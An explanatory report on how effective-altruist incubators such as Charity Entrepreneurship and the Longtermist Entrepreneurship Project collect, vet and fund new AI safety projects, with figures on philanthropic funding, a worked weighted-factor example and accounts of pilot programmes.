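# How effective-altruist incubators find, vet and launch AI safety projects

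## What an incubator does and who pays for AI safety projects

An incubator helps start new projects by supplying some mix of an idea, a co-founder, training and initial funding. Business incubators do this for companies. Since about 2020, a small group of organisations with roots in effective altruism has tried to do the same for AI safety. A new AI safety project is as likely to be a research group, a training course or a campaign as a company, and donors usually fund it.

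Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then try to do it. Early on, they favoured cheap health measures in poor countries, such as malaria nets. Many later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now and may vastly outnumber them. They therefore worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because humanity can recover from most other disasters. They count advanced AI among the largest of these risks. People who don't hold longtermist views may also worry about AI if they expect dangerous systems within ten years, because those systems could harm people alive today.

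*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* describes AI safety as the field that tries to prevent bad outcomes from AI systems and make sure that AI benefits humanity. Technical researchers work on alignment, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as the question of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. They also test models for dangerous abilities. Others in the field work on policy. They draft laws, advise governments, work out what AI companies should have to disclose, and campaign for these measures.

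### Four steps and an invented example

Anyone who sets out to create AI safety projects has to collect ideas, vet them, find people to carry them out, and pay the start-up costs. Programmes take these steps in different orders and put very different amounts of work into each. An invented idea will illustrate the steps: an organisation that supplies AI safety researchers with assistants to book travel, chase invoices and format papers.

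An incubator's staff might look for project ideas by asking thirty researchers what slows them down, and find that eleven complain about administration. This method affects which problems the staff hear about, because people readily name everyday nuisances, but few will volunteer that their whole line of research is a mistake.

Vetting starts with rough arithmetic. Suppose four assistants each support four researchers and save each researcher five hours of a forty-hour week. The sixteen researchers each gain an eighth of their time, for a total of two FTE-years of research a year (an FTE-year is one person's full-time work for a year). This takes four FTE-years of assistants' work and one of a manager's. Using five years of support work to gain two years of research is worthwhile only if researchers are much scarcer than assistants.

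Even the two FTE-years may overstate the project's benefit. An incubator wants to know the counterfactual impact, the difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it. If half of those researchers would have hired an assistant anyway, the gain drops to one FTE-year. The project also carries downside risk, the chance that it leaves the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. A careless assistant with access to a researcher's email could leak unpublished work on how to defeat a model's safeguards.

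If the idea survives vetting, somebody has to run what is effectively a staffing agency for years on a charity's salary. The researcher who first suggested it probably does not want the job and might be bad at it, because the work is recruiting and managing people. So the incubator advertises the role, sets candidates trial tasks and perhaps introduces two of them as potential co-founders.

The new organisation then receives seed funding, its first money, which usually covers its first few months to a year. If the agency has $300,000 and five people costing $6,000 a month each, its runway, the time it can operate on the money it has, is ten months. A new donor may take months to decide, so the founders must start asking for more money around month five or six, with whatever results they have by then. A ten-month runway is therefore a poor fit for an idea that needs three years to show whether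 it works, even if the idea scored well in the vetting.

### Incubators, accelerators and fiscal sponsors

An accelerator is a fixed-length programme that helps existing teams grow faster. It could not help the assistants agency until the agency had founders. An ordinary grantmaker gives money, and sometimes advice, to people who have a plan. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives money and employs staff for a project that has no legal status of its own. The agency might well use one in its first year to accept its grant and run its payroll, but the sponsor would not have come up with the idea for the agency or recruited anyone to lead it.

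People use these labels loosely, so a programme's label is a poor guide to which of the four steps it performs. The *Founder Toolkit*, an online directory for people starting AI safety organisations, listed eight incubators, seven fiscal sponsors and ten venture capital funds in March 2026. One of the eight incubators, Seldon Lab, runs a 12-week programme in San Francisco for very early-stage companies, which is close to what most people mean by an accelerator. Another, Catalyze Impact, matches co-founders and provides mentors and seed funding.

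It is more useful to divide incubators by whether they choose the project or the founder first. An idea-first programme chooses a project and then looks for someone to run it. The best-known example is Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that began with global-health and animal charities. A founder-first programme chooses people before settling what they will build, as Catalyze Impact has done. Idea-first staff have time to compare hundreds of possibilities, but the eventual founder inherits someone else's plan and may not believe in it. Founder-first staff get people who care about their own plan, but they lose ideas that no applicant wants to pursue, which might include useful but dull ones like the assistants agency.

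### Who pays, and how much

Four funders recur in the history of these programmes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, profiles all of them.

- Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and is by far the largest funder in the field.
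- The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which dates from 2019, distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- Manifund, which opened in 2023, is a public funding platform known for regranting, the practice of giving chosen individuals a budget from which they make grants on their own judgement.

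Funders' grants vary enormously in size. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, its regranting programme has paid out $5.1 million in 331 grants, an average of about $15,000. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions that grant and gives the firmest yearly figures that any funder in the field has published. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and other work that brings people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. The speed of this increase seems to have surprised even Coefficient, whose chief executive had warned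 in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. A commitment can cover several years of work, so these sums exceed what grantees spend in the year.

The best source on funding for the whole field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which estimates how much each of eleven funders gives. It gives no total, but its estimates add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These figures cover philanthropic gifts and grants for AI safety. They exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety research and government funding. One government funder is UK AISI, whose Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, has reached £27 million with contributions from companies and foundations.

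Both totals are rough estimates. Some money appears twice, because one funder on the list gives to another. The 2026 total is also partly a projection. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the bulletin doubles six months of growth in a running total. Figures for 2025 giving by Coefficient, the largest funder, also differ. The bulletin estimated $400 million, using public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. Coefficient itself reports $351 million for the kinds of work it names, and Manifund notes in a later edition of the bulletin that Coefficient's grants database shows only $324.3 million for its entire AI fund. It is still safe to say that donors gave about half a billion dollars in 2025 and will give much more in 2026, perhaps three times as much.

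Further growth looks likely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety, and many employees who might also give cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027.

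### Why a grant needs a founder

None of this money can reach the assistants agency while it is only an idea. Grantmakers usually work by comparing applications, and an idea that nobody is working on has no one to apply, write the budget, sign the agreement or answer for the results.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that for many of its best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect incubate an organisation. Once "there was finally something fundable", he writes, the grant far exceeded the standard it had to meet. He doesn't say how many such grants there were or list the attempts that failed, so the letter is evidence that funders sometimes lack projects to fund, but weaker evidence of how often they can help create them.

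One partial remedy is a request for proposals, or RFP, in which a funder describes the work it wants done and publicly offers to pay whoever can do it best. An RFP works when capable people already work in related areas and need only a reason to take up the problem. Berger reports that Coefficient's RFP for technical safety research helped raise its giving in that area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. When the right people have other plans, an RFP can attract unsuitable applicants or none at all.

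A project can have an idea and funding but still lack people who want to do the work. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) includes an example from outside AI, though it involves only two research teams, in a letter from Jennifer Chen of Balsa Research. Balsa campaigns against the Jones Act, the American law that reserves shipping between US ports for American ships, and spent much of its first two years paying academics to study the subject. It gave the two teams about $60,000 in total and has so far had no meaningful results from either. Chen thinks economics students at prestigious universities have so many options that another source of money hardly influences them. Balsa has since moved more of its research in-house.

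Limited staff time keeps grantmakers from doing all the recruiting themselves. Coefficient Giving names it as the main limit on its work. Berger says creating a new grantee takes far more work per dollar at first than writing a larger cheque to an existing one, although he thinks it can bring better results later. A separate incubator is one way to divide this work, but Coefficient has also begun to do more of it directly. Its *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, is a public call for founders of AI safety initiatives, supported by talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

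### Why the market gives little guidance

AI safety projects mostly can't be judged by whether customers pay for them. The founder of an agency that supplied assistants to law firms would know within a year whether the firms would pay, so the agency would need no elaborate vetting. If the assistants instead help researchers make AI less dangerous, the benefit goes to everyone, including people not yet born, and none of them will be charged for it. The researchers might pay a fee, but largely out of grants. The money therefore comes from donors, who don't use the service and can only judge it from outside, so a mediocre project can last as long as it keeps its donors convinced. Some safety work, such as tools for testing models, does have paying customers, and venture capital funds look for such projects. But customers pay for what is useful to them, which may differ from what lowers the risk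 to everyone else.

Results also take years to appear. Berger's example is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient made a first grant of $250,000 to MATS in 2019, when it was a side project of some Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Nobody could have predicted this from the first cohort. The 80% figure doesn't establish how much good the programme did, because it comes from MATS itself and people who win a place on a selective course might have entered the field without it. Berger also chose MATS as an example of success, and other small, odd student projects from 2019 presumably looked much the same but led nowhere.

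The last difficulty is that failure can harm outsiders. When a start-up fails, its investors lose what they put in, and one large success can make up for many such losses. When an AI safety project fails, it can also harm people who never backed it. A research group might publish a technique that makes models more capable without making them safer. A clumsy campaign might make legislators unwilling to meet the next group that asks. A weak organisation might keep others from being funded for years because donors assume the problem is already being handled. These risks are a reason to vet ideas before launch instead of starting many projects and seeing which survive.

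How much vetting AI safety projects justify depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. If it may arrive within a few years, as Coefficient Giving now thinks possible, a year spent comparing ideas uses up much of the time in which any of them could help.

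## Charity Entrepreneurship's method for choosing ideas, 2018 to 2026

Charity Entrepreneurship, whose method the first AI safety incubators copied, spends about six months comparing ideas in a field before it offers any of them to a founder. It has launched charities since 2018. In February 2024 the organisation renamed itself Ambitious Impact, and it now uses the older name for its incubation programme.

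### From hundreds of ideas to a handful

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* lists the steps for a single field. Researchers first spend about 50 hours collecting ideas and aim for a list of 150 to 400. They ask experts and existing charities, read widely and add their own suggestions. For its 2023 research, Charity Entrepreneurship also put out a public call for ideas.

Two researchers then rate each idea separately, spending 2 to 12 minutes on it, and the team keeps about 50. For each of these, the team spends 40 minutes searching for evidence such as randomised trials and half an hour roughly modelling costs and benefits, and scores the ways a charity built on the idea might fail. That leaves about 15. The team interviews at least one expert on each, lists one to six considerations that could rule it out, and spends an hour and a half looking into each of them.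 It spends a total of 700 to 900 hours on the last five to ten ideas, more than half of the whole effort, and two to four reach the founders.

Charity Entrepreneurship spends much of this work looking for reasons to drop ideas, and those "that we can't discredit move forward". In global health policy, an idea had to look five times as cost-effective as the top charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets.

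Charity Entrepreneurship's *Top Health and Development Policy Charity Ideas We're Researching in 2020* reports that, in one round, researchers started with 256 ideas, kept 31 after a quick sort, spent two hours on each and chose seven for 80-hour reports. They recommended two, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2019/2020*.

A good but unfamiliar idea could easily be rejected after two people have thought about it for a few minutes each. Staff do sometimes reconsider ideas they passed over. In its annual report, Charity Entrepreneurship (2025) says that researchers passed over low-risk loans for smallholder farmers in a round that ended in January 2025, then recommended the idea the following financial year. By December a new charity, Better Season Project, was working on the idea in Kenya.

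### The weighted factor model

A weighted factor model is a table that scores each idea on several criteria, multiplies the scores by weights and ranks the sums. In the 2019 version, which Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* explains at length, researchers used four criteria:

- the strength of the idea, including the evidence for it
- limiting factors, such as a shortage of donors or suitable staff
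- the difficulty of carrying it out
- externalities, meaning side effects on everyone else.

Researchers consider downside risk under externalities, where one of the set questions is whether a project could turn people off the whole cause. They can fill in the table by intuition in five minutes or spend twenty hours answering the questions behind it.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Two ideas get scores out of 10 on three criteria, and a high safety score means a low risk of harm.

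| | Impact | Tractability | Safety from harm | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 9 | 5 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Idea B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.9 | 6.4 |

With the first weights, idea A's total is 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.0, and B wins with 6.9. A team that cares more about impact might use the second weights, and then A wins by 7.6 to 6.4. The winner changes only because the weights do, since the team has learnt nothing new about either idea. If tractability and safety keep equal weights, A overtakes B when the weight on impact passes about 0.54. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show that 0.6 is right and 0.5 is wrong.

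Adding up scores also lets a strength make up for any weakness. With the second weights, A would win 7.3 to 6.4 even if its safety score were 0. A team that considers some harms unacceptable therefore needs a separate rule that rejects any idea below a minimum safety score.

The spread of scores also affects how much each criterion counts. If researchers give anything from 2 to 9 for impact but nearly always 4 or 5 for tractability, tractability will hardly affect the ranking, whatever its official weight. Charity Entrepreneurship corrects for this by converting each score into a z-score, which is how many standard deviations it is above or below the criterion's average. This puts the criteria on a common scale, but someone still has to choose the weights.

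The model has advantages. It scores every idea on the same questions, and a reader can see which score produced the result. It also limits how much any one number can affect that result. In an ordinary cost-effectiveness estimate the factors are multiplied, so a project that might affect a trillion insects can rank first despite a tiny chance of working. With the first weights in the example, impact can contribute at most 4 points.

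Charity Entrepreneurship's staff had relied mainly on this model in 2018, but in 2019 they expected to give it between a quarter and a half of the weight in their decisions. The rest would go to cost-effectiveness estimates, expert interviews, and less structured reading and reflection. One flaw they listed was that the model can make non-numerical judgements look like data.

They expected it to work best where many factors matter and hard data is scarce. Charity Entrepreneurship chose it for the two-hour sort of animal-welfare ideas because the evidence there was limited. AI safety fits this description too, which helps explain why the method appeals to people in that field. Nonlinear, an early AI safety incubator, used it. But Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also tried incubation, came to doubt it.

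### Founders and first grants

In the year to March 2025, Charity Entrepreneurship's staff spent about 20% of their time on research, 23% on recruitment and 45% on running programmes, so anyone who copied only the scoring of ideas would miss most of the method.

Staff choose 10 to 20 participants for each programme from thousands of applications. The participants take a two-month course, mostly online. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program*, they do 42 projects with partners, which lets them test the five or six recommended ideas and see who might suit them as a co-founder. Alumni say the co-founder matching is the most valuable part.

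At the end of the course, the new founders send a plan and a budget to the Seed Network, a group of about thirty individual donors. A charity can get up to $200,000, committed within a week of graduation. Four charities raised $647,000 from the autumn 2024 course, and five raised a little over $650,000 the next spring. Ambitious Impact's *Announcing four new charities!* (December 2025) reports a total of $696,000 for four charities, or $174,000 each. Besides Better Season Project, they were a hospital programme for underweight newborns in Nigeria, a network of village groups for safer births in Uganda and an evaluator of anti-poverty charities. None of the four had results yet, so the donors had to judge them on their plans.

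### The health-security round

In 2022 Charity Entrepreneurship tried its method on health security, a field with much less data and some chance of global catastrophe. *CE* (2023), a staff member's account of the round, defines health security as anything that minimises the danger of acute public health events. That covers natural and engineered pandemics and antimicrobial resistance, the spread of germs that existing drugs no longer kill. Staff hoped to find projects that would make a catastrophe less likely and save lives soon enough for a charity to measure.

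The team listed about 150 projects and 30 technologies, shortlisted six ideas and recommended two. One was a charity to campaign for subscription payments to companies that develop new antimicrobials. The other would press for academic guidelines to limit dual-use research of concern, meaning research that others could misuse to cause serious harm. The team was also very excited about developing rapid tests and protective equipment, but doubted that Charity Entrepreneurship was the right organisation to start this work. It wrote full reports on several other ideas, including a campaign against deforestation, but rejected them.

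With so little data, researchers looked for ideas that several kinds of weak evidence supported, including past pandemics, similar campaigns, forecasts and theoretical arguments. They consulted more experts than usual, and at more stages. They also mapped the ways a project might reduce pandemic risk and looked for gaps, whereas in other fields they mostly narrowed a list. They still estimated cost-effectiveness, counting lives saved over the next 50 years, but had to guess some of the most important inputs.

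One such guess was how much a new charity could raise the chance that the US Congress would pass the PASTEUR Act, a bill to fund new antimicrobials. One estimate was that the chance would rise from 7.5% to 20%, and another was that it would rise from 10% to 17.5%. A reader objected that a study of professional lobbying had found an average effect of 0.05 percentage points, 150 times smaller than the lower of these increases. The staff member who had made the lower estimate pointed to case studies of road-safety and food-fortification campaigns, nearly half of which had succeeded, but admitted that the 7.5-point increase was guesswork. The reader had also calculated that even with an effect of only 0.03 points, the charity would cost $35 per year of healthy life gained. So the recommendation could still hold if the guess was far too high, provided that the rest of the model was about right.

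Other readers worried about what the researchers had left out. One thought that the falling cost of gene synthesis (making DNA to order) would soon put biological weapons within reach of many more people, and that this risk was much larger than other biological risks. Staff replied that they hadn't looked into gene synthesis and might have missed something. A team can score every idea on its list carefully and still miss this kind of omission.

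It is harder to say whether the months of comparison were worthwhile. Charity Entrepreneurship justifies its vetting partly with an estimate by Ben Todd, a writer on effective altruism, that using data to pick projects can achieve 3 to 10 times the impact of picking at random. Todd thinks this probably requires a field with at least a fair amount of data. The staff member who wrote up the round still felt that the ranking had gone fairly well, and was more confident in the comparison of project types than of technologies, but conceded that this feeling was not strong evidence.

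### The charities' record

Ambitious Impact says it has helped launch over 50 charities that together reach 75 million people and a billion animals. These figures appear in Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), an interview with Samantha Kagel, who became chief executive in December 2025. Coefficient is not a neutral publisher, because Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, supplied 45% of Ambitious Impact's income in the year to March 2025.

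Reach is also a poor measure of benefit. When Charity Entrepreneurship published similar figures in 2023, a reader in Uganda replied that he could reach a million people there with any message for $10,000, and staff largely agreed.

The share of charities that succeed is a more useful figure, but the best-known estimate comes from Charity Entrepreneurship itself. In *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023), written after 23 launches, staff estimated that 40% of their charities matched or beat the most cost-effective charities in their fields, another 40% were doing some good but at a lower or less certain level, and 20% had closed or might close.

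Several readers found the first 40% too good to be true, since most of the charities were small and young. One asked whether the measurement was circular. If researchers choose an idea because they estimate it is highly effective, any charity that carries it out competently will look highly effective by the same estimate. Joey Savoie, co-founder and chief executive at the time, agreed that this was a concern and said evaluation by outsiders with no reason to favour his charities was a better test.

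By that test the record is good, but there is much less evidence. GiveWell has funded nine of the charities, almost 20% of those launched by March 2025. This probably understates the share that deserve funding, because GiveWell doesn't fund animal charities and many of the others were too new to assess. Animal Charity Evaluators has recommended two of the animal charities.

A grant doesn't always mean that the funder has judged a charity successful, though. According to Ambitious Impact's *Celebrating AIM's Externally Recommended Incubated Charities* (2024), GiveWell recommended $500,000 for Family Empowerment Media to test its campaigns, which broadcast family-planning advice on Nigerian radio, without having evaluated the charity in depth. GiveWell assessed Spiro more fully in *Spiro — Tuberculosis Household Contact Management in Pakistan (February 2025)* (2025), estimating that its work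 that year was about eight times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark. But GiveWell also thought that such a young organisation was more likely to fail, and wasn't sure that Spiro needed its money to fill the funding gap.

All these assessments concern single charities. Giving What We Can says on *AIM*, a page for prospective donors, that it knows of no impact-focused evaluator that has assessed the incubation programme as a whole. The programme's counterfactual impact is therefore an open question.

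About a quarter of the charities close within two years, and Kagel thinks the figure could be higher. She cites the Maternal Health Initiative, which passed the vetting based on a large body of studies. When its founders collected their own data, they found that the studies had measured the wrong outcomes, and the charity closed. Most AI safety projects have no comparable way to find out that an idea was wrong, because they cannot count the disasters they prevent.

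### The 2026 rounds and the question of AI safety

Ambitious Impact has recently loosened its practice of choosing the idea first. Its *Want to start a Philanthropic Organization?* (2025) announced a special round for 2026 to launch three to five organisations that would make philanthropy more effective, such as by advising large donors or training grantmakers. Staff planned to test and recommend ideas as usual, but they also invited experienced people to apply with their own ideas because the area was less explored. They warned that the bar would be high.

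Ambitious Impact kept the stricter rule for global health, where it accepted only applicants without an idea of their own for its September 2026 course.

The animals-only round that starts in February 2027 will depart further from the old method. Ambitious Impact's *AIM’s new approach to incubating for the animals (applications open!)* explains that researchers will mostly recommend "frontier problems" and leave the solutions to the founders. One possible problem is that Asia's largest egg producers kill billions of male chicks, although machines can already determine an embryo's sex before hatching. After the course, founders will get three paid months to study their problem and test solutions before they ask for seed funding.

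Ambitious Impact's stated reason is that animal welfare has few well-tested solutions that nobody is already pursuing. Staff also suspect that some excellent founders never applied because they wanted to find the solution themselves. If they are right, choosing ideas first has deterred good founders in a field where evidence is scarce, and the new round will be the first test of that.

AI safety is not among the fields that Ambitious Impact has announced for 2027. Yanni (2023) posted *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* on an effective altruism forum, and Savoie replied that people had offered funding for such work many times, but he did not expect the organisation to take it up however much was available. He wrote that no member of staff considered AI the top cause. Their reasons varied but clustered around "something close to epistemic scepticism", and his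 own view was similar.

Savoie didn't explain what that meant. The account of the health-security round explains the staff's doubts about catastrophic risks in general more fully, though it doesn't discuss AI. Staff thought preventing extinction was worthwhile, but they doubted that anyone could identify the biggest future risks by speculating about technology that doesn't exist yet, or that an organisation could succeed without a clear way to measure its results. The author also thought Charity Entrepreneurship would want to see how its health-security charities fared before it took on another field that bordered on existential risk.

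Savoie also said that many organisations had already tried to incubate AI safety projects and had achieved little given the money and talent available. He recommended the post-mortem of one of them, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, for an explanation.

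## The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, 2020 to 2021

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the first documented attempt at a longtermist incubator, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, from April 2020 to May 2021. It covered AI safety, pandemics, civilisation's ability to withstand disasters, and projects to strengthen the effective altruism movement. Incubators were rare in the movement. An editor of the project's EA Forum wiki entry, *Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, could at first name only one other, Charity Entrepreneurship.

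The project had no website, so many people first heard of it from the post-mortem that its three organisers published in August 2021. Most of the evidence about it comes from them, but they had less reason than most incubators to exaggerate because they were no longer raising money for it.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave $180,000 in February 2020 for preliminary costs, with the Centre for Effective Altruism as fiscal sponsor, and another $500,000 in September. These were large grants for the field at the time, when the Long-Term Future Fund spent only $1.4 million in all of 2020. Most of the second grant went unused, and Open Philanthropy got $451,264 of it back in March 2023, which brought its total contribution down to about $229,000. The organisers estimated in 2021 that they had spent about $300,000, including grants to participants that the Long-Term Future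 Fund partly paid for. They and their colleagues had put in the equivalent of about two years of full-time work.

The organisers said the project closed mainly for lack of staff. One of them left in autumn 2020 after an unexpected offer of a job that seemed likely to do more good. Another went to graduate school, and the third didn't want to run an incubator alone. One of the three doubted the project's value, and the organisers conceded that some or all of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether incubation works. The pilots are better evidence, though they were small and the organisers ran them to learn quickly, not to launch as many projects as possible.

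### Who wanted to start something

In June 2020 the organisers sent out two surveys to find out how many people were interested in starting longtermist projects. More than 250 people replied. Over the year, word of mouth and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, brought in about 100 more. Most respondents showed early signs of entrepreneurial leanings, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. The standard for longtermist experience was not especially high, requiring roughly one or two years' work in a field such as AI safety or biosecurity and the ability to contribute to it.

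The organisers had promoted the surveys only moderately and suspected that they had missed many people, so the true number of experienced people was probably higher than the 25 they reached. They were still surprised by how many of those who came forward were junior.

Respondents liked the idea of a database of project ideas, an online group for longtermist entrepreneurs and one-to-one coaching. Many said they lacked money or time. But when the organisers interviewed 40 potential founders in early 2021, most said money wasn't holding them back. Some without the right connections didn't know how to approach funders, but more often the interviewees lacked a clear structure in which to work on a project and advisers who could help them think it through.

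The interviews also seemed to confirm that only one to three dozen people had both kinds of experience. But most interviewees came from the survey or from referrals, so the interviews add little independent evidence.

There weren't enough of these people to build a programme around, so the organisers looked for other groups. They considered entrepreneurs from the technology industry who were new to effective altruism and wanted an idea for their next company. But they found almost no longtermist ideas of the kind these entrepreneurs knew how to pursue, with a product, quick feedback from customers and a fast route to growth. The organisers also considered people who had run effective altruism groups or handled their administration. These people could start projects that served the movement. Clifford told a reader that such projects didn't require deep knowledge of AI or biology. Neither group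 was an obvious source of founders for technical AI safety research.

Leung had meanwhile tried advising existing organisations. In summer 2020 she ran strategy sessions for three longtermist start-ups, covering how their work was supposed to achieve its effect and how they would measure it. The teams rated the sessions very useful. Her offers of coaching, introductions to mentors and help with hiring were less popular.

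Leung nevertheless ended the pilot, because she thought the teams would have had most of these discussions anyway and could have found reasonable support elsewhere. Her judgement is more informative than the ratings, which measured how much the teams liked the sessions rather than what difference the sessions made. There was also little room to expand. The organisers thought there were fewer than 20 longtermist start-ups in total, and the most promising ones mostly had the contacts they needed.

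### Ten weeks to find a project

The organisers ran the fellowship in autumn 2020 as a founder-first programme. Ten people joined without committing to an idea and spent ten weeks looking for ideas and testing them. They had weekly coaching, group meetings, materials on how to do this, and introductions to advisers.

Fellows worked an average of 16 hours a week. The organisers had made the programme part-time so that people with other commitments could join at short notice, and to leave themselves time for other pilots. But this gave each fellow only about 160 hours, or four full working weeks, to find an idea, test it, look for a co-founder and write a plan. By contrast, Charity Entrepreneurship's staff spend months comparing ideas before their founders arrive. The organisers later said they would almost certainly have explored a full-time version next.

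The programme cost about $80,000, of which $50,000 was staff time and $30,000 was stipends. Staff and advisers worked roughly 1,300 hours on it, nearly as many as the fellows, who together worked about 1,500.

One fellow dropped out, and the other nine formed two pairs and five one-person teams. Each of the seven teams could request up to about $100,000. Five applied, requesting a total of $464,500, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021). Four grantmakers judged the applications: Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, Jonas Vollmer of EA Funds, Kit Harris of Longview Philanthropy and Sjir Hoeijmakers of Founders Pledge. They rejected two and made three offers.

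| Purpose | First payment | Possible renewal | Outcome by August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on physical safety and productivity | $53,000 for six months | $53,000 | Accepted |
| Exploring ways to bring people into effective altruism | $30,000 for three months | $30,000 | Team unlikely to accept |
| Living costs during a career change | $16,000 | None | Recipient found a job instead |

The first payments came to $99,000, about a fifth of what the five groups had asked for. A reader asked whether offers ten times as large would have changed the recipients' minds. One of the organisers replied that they didn't know, but that the panel had set aside more than $300,000 and so was not short of money. The team offered $30,000 had requested less. The person offered $16,000 had pitched a venture, but the panel wanted to encourage a career change instead.

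The organisers concluded that the programme had some value but fell short of their hopes. The fellows were enthusiastic, but the funders didn't fully trust them to make their ideas work on their own. The organisers also admitted that they had been so keen on the fellows that they hadn't fully challenged them on the limits of their expertise. Incubator staff may easily make this mistake after coaching someone every week.

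Only one of the seven groups accepted money, but the other six projects were not necessarily bad. Two groups never applied, and two turned down their offers. The panel rejected the other two, which reflects the opinion of four grantmakers in the winter of 2020, and nobody can check that opinion against what the projects would have achieved.

### Short runways and checkpoints

The only accepted grant went to Josh Jacobson, who planned to study practical ways to keep longtermists safe and productive, such as cleaner air, preparation for earthquakes or nuclear war, and second citizenships. He had asked for $106,000 for a year. The panel gave him half and made the other half depend on a satisfactory progress report after six months. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund split the cost equally.

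Vollmer, who explained the decision in the fund's report, liked Jacobson's detailed plan and his focus on producing results quickly. He also thought Jacobson could save time for several organisations already studying the same questions. He worried most that people might spend too much effort on small risks. He put the yearly chance of an earthquake in San Francisco at about 2%, the expected share of residents killed at 0.03%, and the share of those deaths that preparation could prevent at 30%. Multiplying these gives a preventable risk of just under two in a million per person per year. A longtermist organisation that spent many hours preparing for that would probably be wasting its staff's time. He also feared that detailed reports on personal dangers would make readers needlessly anxious.

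In his later notes, Jacobson discarded ideas after similar rough calculations. He estimated that an average American aged 30 would lose about 17 days of life expectancy to driving over the next ten years. He doubted that his advice could recover even five of those days, so he moved on to other risks. He also considered a navigation app that would choose the safest route, and tested the idea by asking whether drivers would be safer if they avoided interstate highways. They apparently would not, because interstates had one death for every 180 million miles driven, compared with one for every 104 million on other roads. This vetting was quick and sensible, but it had little to do with AI safety.

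Funders also liked short grants with checkpoints for other projects. The organisers found that funders wanted ambitious new organisations, but some hesitated to support untested ideas without supervision if a project could do harm. They were more willing to take risks with founders who understood the dangers unusually well, had active advisers whom the funders trusted, and tested risky steps on a small, temporary scale first. Funders more readily supported useful projects with modest aims.

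A checkpoint lets a funder stop before spending much, and it gives the founder a reason to ask for advice. But a founder with three months of funding has to start looking for the next grant almost immediately. An experienced person with a secure job might reasonably refuse such an offer, which would leave the funder with less experienced applicants.

Checkpoints also work better against gradual harms than sudden ones. A funder may notice at six months that a campaign group is losing the trust of legislators, and withdraw. But if a research group publishes a dangerous technique in its second week, the review comes too late. Somebody has to examine the plan for that kind of project before the first payment, however short the runway is.

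### Fifteen ideas and their patrons

In spring 2021 the organisers reversed the order and started with ideas. They compiled a long list from published and private lists, then picked 15. Each idea had to look promising, be ready to start soon and not require a lot of specialist knowledge. It also needed a "patron", a respected member of the effective altruism community who could advise whoever took it on.

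The organisers asked each patron what the project would need, searched for suitable founders and approached them. The patron was then supposed to assess the candidates. Only one of the 15 ideas reached that stage.

This is partly because most entries in the source lists were between one sentence and a few paragraphs long, and few had been carefully vetted. An entry that short can name a problem and suggest an organisation to tackle it, but a founder also needs to know what the staff would do each week, who would use the results, and why nobody is doing the work already. When the organisers asked the patrons such questions, they found that some ideas needed a research project first and others wouldn't be worth pursuing for several years.

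The patrons' enthusiasm faded too. Of the potential patrons the organisers contacted, 80% were interested, but 44% decided that the timing was wrong and 22% grew less keen on their ideas when discussing them in detail. The pilot had only 15 ideas, so each percentage probably represents only a few people. Even so, the results suggest that an expert's recommendation shouldn't count as vetting, because an expert may sincerely recommend an idea after five minutes' thought and change their mind after an hour.

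Undeveloped ideas were one obstacle. Another was that most patrons wanted the incubator to keep supporting the founder after the match, which the organisers couldn't promise because they didn't know how long their own project would last. The project closed that May. A stable incubator might have taken more of the 15 ideas further, but the pilot doesn't show how many.

The search for founders went better than the organisers had expected. They found some promising candidates for every idea, including those that needed specialised experience. Of the roughly 50 people they approached, 90% replied, 22% offered to advise and 24% (about 12) applied to lead the project.

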